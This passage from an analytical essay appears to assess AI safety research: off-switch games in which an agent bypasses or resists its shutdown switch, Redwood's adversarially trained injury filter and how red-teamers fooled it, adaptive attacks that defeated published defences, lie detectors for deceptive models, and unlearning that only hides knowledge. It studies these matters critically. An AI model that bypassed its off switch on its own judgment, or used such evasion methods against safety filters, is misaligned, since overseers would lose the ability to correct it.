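The original game lasts for one round, and the agent loses nothing by asking the person. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changed both conditions.

Freedman and Gleave first let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would comply, since it has learned that the action isn't worth taking. With 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on and proposing the other action. They fixed this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. If the person still says "shut off", the robot can infer that nothing else is worth trying.

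In longer games, the robot may also propose plans that are too complicated for a person to judge reliably. It could ask about one small step at a time, but the effort of answering adds up, and few people would want a household robot that requests permission before it picks up each mug. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 4 more than acting at once, so the robot stops asking once the burden of an answer exceeds 4.

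The robots' failures in these games were fairly mild. They typically paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action that had prompted the shutdown order. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. This result is encouraging, but the games assume that the robot's model of human preferences is correct, so the result doesn't answer Carey's objection.

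### A person who sees less than the AI

Even when a person is perfectly rational and giving feedback takes no effort, the AI may know things the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this difference in knowledge alone can give the AI a reason to bypass its off switch.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has received code that works on one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it yields 0:

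| Operating system (seen by the person) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

*The assistant sees which column applies.*

If the assistant always waits for approval, a person with version 1.0 expects an average of (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 from the code and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = +2 and approves. The result is 0 half the time and averages +2 the other half, so always waiting yields an average of +1.

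The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting for approval only when the code is modern. Legacy code yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. With modern code, the person refuses on version 1.0, for 0, and approves on version 2.0, for +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, which Garber and colleagues prove is the best possible result for this pair. All of the improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the person would have blocked because they couldn't tell it from the modern code that crashes the computer.

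If the person could see the code as well as the version, they would approve both helpful combinations and block the others. Always waiting would then yield (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is among the best policies when the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. The 2016 theorem is a special case.

Partial remedies, such as telling the person more, can make the problem worse. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the AI waits less often when the person has more information or the AI has less. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect. These changes can make new strategies worthwhile, in which the AI's decision to wait is itself a signal to the person.

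In this game, the person is better off on average when the assistant bypasses the switch, and the assistant isn't pursuing a goal of its own. But the person has to trust that the assistant has judged the situation correctly, and an off switch exists for cases where it hasn't.

### Whether this counts against the original paper

None of these results shows a mistake in *The Off-Switch Game*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they made the model as simple as possible. They list complications for future work, including repeated interaction, a wrong model and a person who is unsure of the robot's plans. They also point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Gleave adds that, as far as he knows, the team never believed they had solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

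Theory normally progresses this way, with researchers proving a result under strong conditions and others finding out which conditions matter. Each step here produced something more precise than a refutation, such as Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers or Garber and colleagues' condition on what the person knows. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond continue the work in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, where they ask whether agents still defer when there are several of them.

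This defence works for the theorem but less well for the broader statements around it. The conclusion in the 2016 abstract is that an appropriate level of uncertainty "leads to safer designs", with no mention that the robot's model has to be right. Someone who read only the abstract would not have learned how much the conclusion depends on that condition until Carey's paper.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs agents that satisfy the five requirements for corrigibility proposed in 2015, plus a sixth. But it also describes a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than one would like. Checking a proof like this therefore includes checking whether its definition of corrigibility covers everything we want from the agent.

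### A current claim: provably corrigible agents

In the July 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) announced "the first implementable framework for corrigibility". In November, Nayebi changed this to "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", and the February 2026 workshop version keeps the new wording. Naming the game makes the scope much clearer, although "complete" is a stronger word than anything in the first version.

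Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. Deference, the most heavily weighted, is +1 when the agent waits for approval and −1 when it acts alone or switches itself off. The other four reward the agent for keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait.

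In a single round, the agent therefore always waits. This doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain, as it did in the original game, because the designer rewards waiting directly. The conditions that caused trouble earlier now look like this:

| Condition | Its role in Nayebi's one-round result |
|---|---|
| A reliable person | Not needed for the agent to wait, but needed to guarantee that the person benefits |
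| A correct reward model | Needed, with at most a small error in any situation |
| Free feedback | Still assumed, and the agent asks before every action |
| A person who sees everything the AI sees | No longer needed |

The theorems place a stricter condition on the reward model than the abstract does. According to the abstract, the guarantee holds even if the agent learns each score with a small mean-squared error, which is an average over situations. The theorems instead require a limit on the largest error in any situation. If the error is 1 in one case out of 10,000 and zero in the rest, the mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but the largest error is 1. Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as the standard machine learning problem of estimating the scores accurately. That includes learning a deference score that stays correct in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun agents show how a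 learned goal can go wrong in such situations.

Nayebi's third theorem extends the result to many rounds, but its conditions in the July version are very restrictive. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2*B*γ / (1 − γ), where *B* is the largest total score possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. One of these margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, while *B* is more than four times that weight. So 8γ / (1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than 1/81 as much as one now, whereas reinforcement learning often uses discount factors around 0.99. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for agents that look further ahead, but this also increases *B*, so γ must still be below 1/9.

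The bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. It contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ = 1/9 and ten rounds, this factor is about 436 million, and smaller values of γ make it larger. Unless the errors are extremely small, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1.

The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It allows some error only if the agent's worst expected task score during safe operation exceeds the maximum possible task score, which can't happen. If the two are equal, it allows none.

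Nayebi also addresses successors, the fourth of the 2015 requirements, by assuming that every new agent inherits the five scores. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can change the scores, no general procedure can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave. Checks over a limited number of steps are still possible.

No published reply appears to examine these conditions. The one-round theorem doesn't depend on the discount factor or the number of rounds, so it is the safer result to cite.

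## Checking how hard the authors tried to make the method fail

Unlike the proofs about shutdown, which hold for every case that meets their conditions, an experiment covers only the cases somebody tried. When researchers report few failures, their method may be reliable, or they may not have looked hard enough. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, announced a text filter that almost never failed. Four months later, after testing it harder, the team wrote that the announcement had been too positive.

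### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood wanted to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never did one forbidden thing. The wider concern was AI systems used where a single failure could be a catastrophe, so good average performance isn't enough. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that someone gets injured in the new sentence, and the system discards the sentence if the estimate is above a threshold. An injury was anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

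The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled. Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the researchers searched for passages likely to contain one, such as those with the word "sliced" near a sword and no mention of bread. About 10% of the training passages contained an injury.

They then used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a model gets wrong, adding them to its training data and retraining it. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand to fool the classifier. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these into 12,514 more. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

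For the final test, the team collected 100,033 new passages without selecting for violence. People judged that 2,447 of them (2.4%) involved an injury, and the final classifier missed two of these. About 0.003% of the passages it let through involved an injury, a rate roughly 900 times lower than without a filter. The filter also barely reduced the quality of the stories. Raters preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

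But the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, also missed two. The whole improvement on ordinary stories came from a very strict threshold. The system rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%, which meant also rejecting around a quarter of the harmless passages. This is a minor problem when a language model can write another sentence, but it would be a serious one in a task where most refusals matter.

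Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool on purpose. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to produce a passage describing an injury that the baseline classifier missed, and 26 minutes to produce one that the final version missed. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The passages that fooled the final version also seemed somewhat milder, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier.

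### The announcement and the correction

In its May 2022 announcement, Redwood described the project as a highly reliable injury filter and as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of AI systems deceiving their developers. It did disclose that adversarial training had made no clear difference on ordinary stories.

Comparison with random sampling made the search tool look very powerful. To find one failure of the baseline classifier by random sampling, the team would have had to label about 30,000 passages, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8, which is over 1,000 times cheaper. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. When the team ran that comparison, the advantage was much smaller. Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure of the baseline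 classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. For the final classifier, they took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The team described this as a doubling of speed, but the averages show speedups of 1.5 and 1.7 times.

Another reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and asked whether the project had worked at all, since attackers needed only twice as long as before. A team member replied that there had been real progress and guessed that a person without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier, though nobody had tried this yet.

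In September, the team published its later findings. With the tool, one researcher had needed about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass. The researcher could write the last sentence as well as the first three, and the story generator would have been unlikely to produce that last sentence. But the team had deliberately allowed such attacks because it wanted a classifier that stayed reliable in strange situations.

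The classifier had also failed to learn from much of its adversarial training data. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it rated more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages as harmless, although people had labelled most passages of this kind injurious. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' writing style and flag passages that had them. If so, the doubled search time is weak evidence of how the classifier would do against someone with a different style.

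The team wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim and regretted giving a misleading impression, and it added a notice to the original announcement. The claim of high reliability was broken, in the sense used for the vase experiment, because it failed under a harder test in its original setting, though the result of two misses in 100,033 ordinary passages still stands.

The paper's abstract is more accurate than the announcement. It limits the gain in robustness to "the adversarial attacks that we trained on", which is still correct. But the introduction says that strict thresholds allow "a high degree of worst-case reliability". Tests on random passages from ordinary stories can't establish that, because they measure typical performance. The exploding eyes example is better evidence about the worst case.

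### Was the failure predictable?

An anonymous group of critics wrote in 2023 that Redwood's outcome was entirely unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had tried for almost a decade to protect image classifiers from deliberate attacks and failed. Redwood had also chosen a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker may write anything. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading earlier work more thoroughly or talking to people in that field.

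Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood on later work, answered that people can tell this kind of story about any ambitious project after it fails. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects on the same grounds. Still, he thought the team should have started with the simplest possible case, and Redwood moved in that direction after the paper.

Redwood defended the project by saying that it had taught the team a lot and hadn't shown adversarial training to be hopeless. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and the team had updated it only once while collecting passages with the final tool. Many failures probably happened because the classifier didn't understand the sentence, and a larger model might have understood it. One participant recalled breaking a text classifier from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, but needing the tool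 to break Redwood's.

This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means the project is weak evidence either way about whether better-executed adversarial training would work. Steinhardt is right that a poor record doesn't make a new attempt pointless, but it should make readers slower to believe an announcement of success.

### The record on image classifiers

In image recognition, an adversarial example is usually a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. They left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed protection only against attackers who can't see inside the classifier. Each of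 the nine papers argued that its defence withstood attackers who knew how it worked.

Six of the nine failed completely and one failed partly. Athalye and colleagues kept to the conditions that each paper had set, such as how much an attacker may change a picture, so these claims broke in their own settings. For five of the nine, the accuracy on altered pictures was:

| Defence | In the original paper | After the re-test |
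|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the picture before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training in two stages | 16% | 15% |

*The data sets and the permitted changes differ between rows, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.*

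The claim in the last row held up, and it was by far the most modest. Athalye and colleagues explain that its authors had reported a low figure because they had tested their defence with a strong attack. Standard adversarial training also held up, keeping 47% accuracy, so recoding the pixels did worse than the adversarial training it was meant to improve. The researchers who proposed random resizing had considered a more thorough attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. When Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, accuracy fell to zero.

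After this, researchers improved their testing. In 2017, almost no defence papers included an adaptive test, one designed by someone who knows the method and is trying to make it fail. By 2020, nearly all of them did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to see whether this had solved the problem. Its attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Most then did no better than a baseline classifier, while a few kept part of their advantage. The teams behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team didn't reply.

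A paper that looks careful can still overstate how well its method works. In one of these cases, Tramèr and colleagues thought a defence's authors had done everything right, and expected the defence to withstand their attacks. They still reduced one version's accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

The original authors often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the authors' attempts and used tools that everyone in the field already had. In one paper, two versions of a test succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, though they normally agree to within a few percentage points. This led Tramèr and colleagues to check the test's code, and they found that it left out a standard step. Readers can sometimes spot such a discrepancy in a paper's results without running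 any code.

The team picked papers that illustrated different ideas, and took only one where several seemed likely to fail in the same way, so thirteen failures out of thirteen is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. But the team chose the papers before it knew the results, and reported every case. The nine defences from 2018 are closer to a complete count, since they were all the papers of their kind at one conference.

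Checklists have not replaced trying to make a method fail. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence only appears robust because it makes standard attacks malfunction. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't catch every case, so passing it doesn't prove that a defence is robust.

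The same pattern has appeared with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

The main claim that has held up is the one for adversarial training of image classifiers. Eight years after the ICLR re-test, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it among the defences that withstand adaptive tests. The paper also reports that it works poorly with large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and doesn't protect against kinds of attack it wasn't built for. Adversarial training is manageable for pictures because there is a strict limit on what the attacker may change. Redwood used the same basic technique without such a limit.

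### Who tested, for how long and with what knowledge

These cases suggest checking who tested a method and what they were trying to achieve. Redwood told its contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat cut the day before. Redwood's researchers tried other strategies and found much more blatant failures. If a paper reports only that "red-teamers" (people hired to attack a system) found mild problems, their instructions may be the reason they found nothing worse.

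Outsiders have less reason to stop testing a method once it passes, but they need access to it and somewhere to publish a refutation. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences, but nobody outside Aligned AI could get the CoinRun agent's code.

A paper should also report how long people searched, including the searches that failed. Search time is harder to interpret. Athalye and colleagues argue that if one defence takes a second to break and another takes ten, the second is no more robust. This is convincing when a computer does the work, because the attacker only has to wait. Redwood's attackers were paid people, so doubling the time they need raises the cost of an attack. But 26 minutes of a contractor's time is still cheap, and Redwood had aimed for a classifier that nobody could fool.

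Finally, testers have to know the finished method and attack that version. Redwood's final classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled its predecessors. It would have looked very robust if the team had tested it only on those passages, but contractors who attacked it directly kept finding new failures. One reader gave the passage about the exploding eyes to GPT-3, which identified the violence when it went through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because the researcher had written the passage to fool a different model. To compare the two models, someone would have to attack GPT-3 as well. If authors change a defence after an adaptive test, they also need a new test.

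### What a count of zero can show

Papers often report that a method never failed in testing. Medical researchers face the same situation when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, and they use a formula called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule in such cases.

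The formula comes from the chance of *n* successes in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *p*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. The approximation is good when *n* is above 30.

If the agent in the vase experiment had broken nothing in its 500 test layouts, the upper limit would be 3/500, or 0.6%, so the agent might still break a vase in one layout out of 170. If Redwood's classifier had missed nothing in 100,033 passages, the limit would be 0.003%, or up to 30,000 injuries in a billion passages. With two misses, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and the limit rises to 0.006%.

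Lower limits quickly become expensive. To bring the limit down to one in a million, Redwood would have needed three million passages without a miss. At the labelling price in its announcement, that would have cost about $1 million.

The count also depends on noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Two people labelled each of Redwood's test passages, and a third settled any disagreement. If the labellers overlooked an injury that the classifier had also overlooked, the passage counted as a success.

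Even a perfect count doesn't show how easily a person searching for failures would find one. The rule of three assumes that future cases are independent and come from the same source as the test cases. The final classifier missed about one ordinary passage in 50,000, so a contractor who tried 200 random passages in 26 minutes would have a 0.4% chance of finding a miss. But contractors with the tool found one every 26 minutes on average, because they changed each attempt in response to the score of the one before.

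Suppose a filter fails on one passage in a trillion. A random test of 100,000 passages would almost certainly find nothing, and the rule would give the same limit of 0.003% as for a filter that never fails. Yet someone who knows such a passage can break the filter at the first attempt. Searchers choose their attempts, so the number of attempts can't replace *n* in the formula. If twenty people search for a week and find nothing, that is useful evidence about how hard the method is to break, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

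## Checking that the test measures the problem

Redwood's labellers could tell whether a passage contained an injury by reading it, but many safety problems concern things nobody can observe directly, such as what a model knows or how it would behave if nobody were testing it. In those cases, researchers measure something visible that usually accompanies the property they care about. If a method improves the measure but not the property, running more cases of the same test won't reveal the problem. A control experiment can reveal it by changing something that should affect the score under one explanation but not under another.

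### Finding what a model knows

A language model may write something false even though it has the information to answer correctly. For example, it may be imitating a common misconception in its training text or giving the kind of answer that human raters liked. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to find the truth in a model's activations instead of its written answers. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text.

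Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't need anyone to supply correct answers. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word itself should no longer stand out. They then train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a number *p* between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

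[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency. "Yes" and "No" can't both be right, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, which treat both answers as probably true, give 1.13.

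This formula doesn't refer to truth. Burns and colleagues connect it to truth by arguing that truth has a consistency property that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", so a probe with a low loss has probably found the model's representation of what is true.

The results seemed to support this. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one option. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The abstract gives the four-point gain as an average over six models, but the calculation leaves out one that had been trained on nine of the ten data sets. The paper explains this exclusion, and the reason is good, but including the model would have reduced the gain to 1.2 points.

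Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since the models behaved similarly when the preceding questions had correct answers, according to a footnote. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model represented correct answers internally but didn't output them.

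Burns and colleagues also tried a variant that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations of the paired texts differ most. It scored 70.1%, which raised doubts about the paper's main argument because the consistency requirement accounted for only about one of the four points. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside language models. But it could also mean that the method finds whatever feature is prominent, which in these data sets happened to be the right answer.

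### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the second explanation was the better one. It began with a short proof that a probe can match the loss of a perfect truth probe by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Such a probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

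The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might still favour truth in practice, so the Google DeepMind team tested this on film reviews. With ordinary prompts, the probe did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The team then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Whether a probe did so depended only on the random numbers used to start its training.

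Real data sets are more likely to contain people's opinions than random words such as "banana". When the prompts included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched in two places. In either case, the probes had not found the answer to the question. A classifier trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

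Earlier the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann had found a similar failure without adding any distraction, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained CCS probes on simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes achieved losses between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. CCS doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the scoring uses whichever labelling works better, which makes 50% the lowest possible score. In two of the three network layers tested, the probes' average output was above 0.96 for the plain statements and below 0.04 for the negated ones, whether or not they were true. The probes had learned to recognise negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent.

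Correct labels don't guarantee success either. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as cities and animals. These probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the same kind of facts in negated form, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

They doubt that stricter consistency rules would help. The probability that a statement is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, also equals 1. Any rule based on probabilities adding up correctly will accept many properties like "true and widely believed" along with truth.

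Other researchers could reproduce CCS's accuracy on ordinary prompts, but they could no longer treat it as evidence that CCS finds what a model knows. The banana experiment would have been an easy control to run at the start. It adds an irrelevant word to prompts at random and checks whether the probe's output tracks that word or the answer. Burns and colleagues did call their work an initial step, and they noted that they had not tested it on models that lie.

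Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later worked out why CCS tends to find prominent features. They trained probes with only one of the two loss terms, on five data sets where the full method works well. Probes trained with only the confidence term averaged 81% to 100% accuracy, while those trained with only the consistency term, which was supposed to identify truth, averaged 60% to 70%. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot.

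Newer methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other ways of getting true answers from a model without correct labels for the task. The tests used school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. When that feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, almost every method followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even when the prompt asked for the facts.

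Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the correct answers. The methods are meant for questions that people can't answer, where a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still uses the original description of CCS, introducing it as a way to extract "latent factual beliefs".

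### Testing a lie detector requires a real lie

Such probes could catch a model that says something it believes to be false. Testing this requires models that actually lie, which are hard to make. Researchers can train a model to say that the sky is green, but it might come to represent the sky as green, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. In either case, there would be no hidden belief for the probe to detect.

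Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A lie detector might therefore have failed on these models because there was no lie to detect, or succeeded by picking up something else. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 new models and checked their beliefs by reading their written reasoning and giving them other tasks. One model was trained to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it used the feminine form, which a memorised denial alone would not explain.

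Three detectors that rely on activations or word probabilities had done well on models instructed to lie, with a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) between 81% and 85%. On the 13 trained models, it fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 82%. Cooney and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly unfair because they had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

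They also re-ran an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though a weaker signal may be useful alongside other kinds of audit.

Even a perfect detector of false statements wouldn't detect all deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A test of a deception detector has to include cases like these.

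### Removing knowledge from a model

Researchers would also like to delete knowledge from a model, for example to protect someone's privacy or prevent misuse. The obvious way is to train a new model without the relevant data, but this is very expensive, so "unlearning" methods change an existing model instead. The hidden property here is whether the information is still in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

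Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Meta's Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They replaced about 1,500 distinctive expressions in the text with generic ones, such as "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy". The model's continuations of this altered text served as examples of what a model that had never read the books might write. They then trained the model to continue the original text in the same way. This took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with over 184,000 such hours for the model's original training.

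Asked to complete "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the new model wrote "a talking cat and a dragon". To measure the change, Eldan and Russinovich gave it 300 prompts based on the books and had GPT-4 judge how much familiarity each continuation showed. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general tests fell only slightly. They write in the abstract that the method can "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content".

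Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the published model more broadly and found that parts of the claim held up. The model scored 77% lower than the original on their measure of familiarity, and it also scored lower than the original on prompts translated into Spanish and Russian. The training reduced familiarity more than telling the original model to act as if it didn't know the books.

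On trivia questions, however, the altered model answered short questions about the books slightly better than the original model did, and the two differed little when choosing between two answers. Probes trained on the altered model's activations also identified the right answer to easy questions as accurately as before. The alteration had unintentionally removed some of the model's familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films.

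Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score was particularly favorable to the method. A continuation scores highly if it contains terms from the books, and the training had taught the model to avoid those terms. A model that still knew the books could therefore get a low score by avoiding words like "Hogwarts". Giving the model an ordinary quiz on the books before and after the training would have exposed this.

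The claim about erasure was therefore reinterpreted as well. The altered model writes fewer passages that sound like Harry Potter, which may be enough for someone worried about copyright but not for someone who needs the information to be gone. Eldan and Russinovich reported small leaks, such as "Hogwarts" appearing in a list of fictional schools. They also warned that their prompts might miss less direct ways of getting at the information, and released the model so that others could look for them. The abstract mentions neither the leaks nor the warning.

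### Gone or only hidden?

A quiz also has limits, because a model that fails every question might still contain the answers in a form that the questions don't bring out. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) therefore starts from a definition of removal. For example, if an unlearning method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should look no different from how they would have looked if the year had been 1949. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the correct answer is zero, so someone who examined the weights would learn nothing about the answer.

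Nobody can directly check whether unlearning removed facts from a model's weights, because that would mean comparing the model with one from a world where the facts were different. Deeb and Roger approximated this check with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events. After a model had supposedly unlearned all the dates, they taught it some of them again and asked about the others. A model that also gets the others right can't have learned them from the retraining, so they must have been in its weights all along.

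The earlier approach had no such safeguard. Researchers retrained a model on the deleted material and measured how quickly its performance returned, but they couldn't tell how much the model was recovering and how much it was learning from scratch.

Deeb and Roger tested three kinds of unlearning on information from the model's original training, using settings that barely harmed its other knowledge. In every case they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. The test was multiple choice, so some of that accuracy could come from guessing, and the share of facts that survived isn't necessarily 88%. But if there are four options and the original model gets 75% right, a model with no information left would get 25% by guessing, which is only a third of the original accuracy and far below the 88% recovered.

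Failure to recover the dates would have been weaker evidence, since another method might still find them. The test can show that information was hidden but can only suggest that it is gone. A failure to recover information, like a failure to break a defence, is stronger evidence the harder someone tried.

They also found that removal could look more robust for invented birthdays they had taught the model than for facts from its original training. Invented facts are useful in experiments because nobody can guess them and researchers know exactly where the model learned them. But the knowledge people want to remove usually comes from the original training, so success with invented facts may not carry over.

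*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resists relearning better than several older ones, though less well than a model retrained without the data. The experiment used TOFU, a collection of biographies of fictitious authors. The result is therefore good evidence that the method outperforms the older ones on recently taught facts, but weaker evidence about anything the model learned in its original training.

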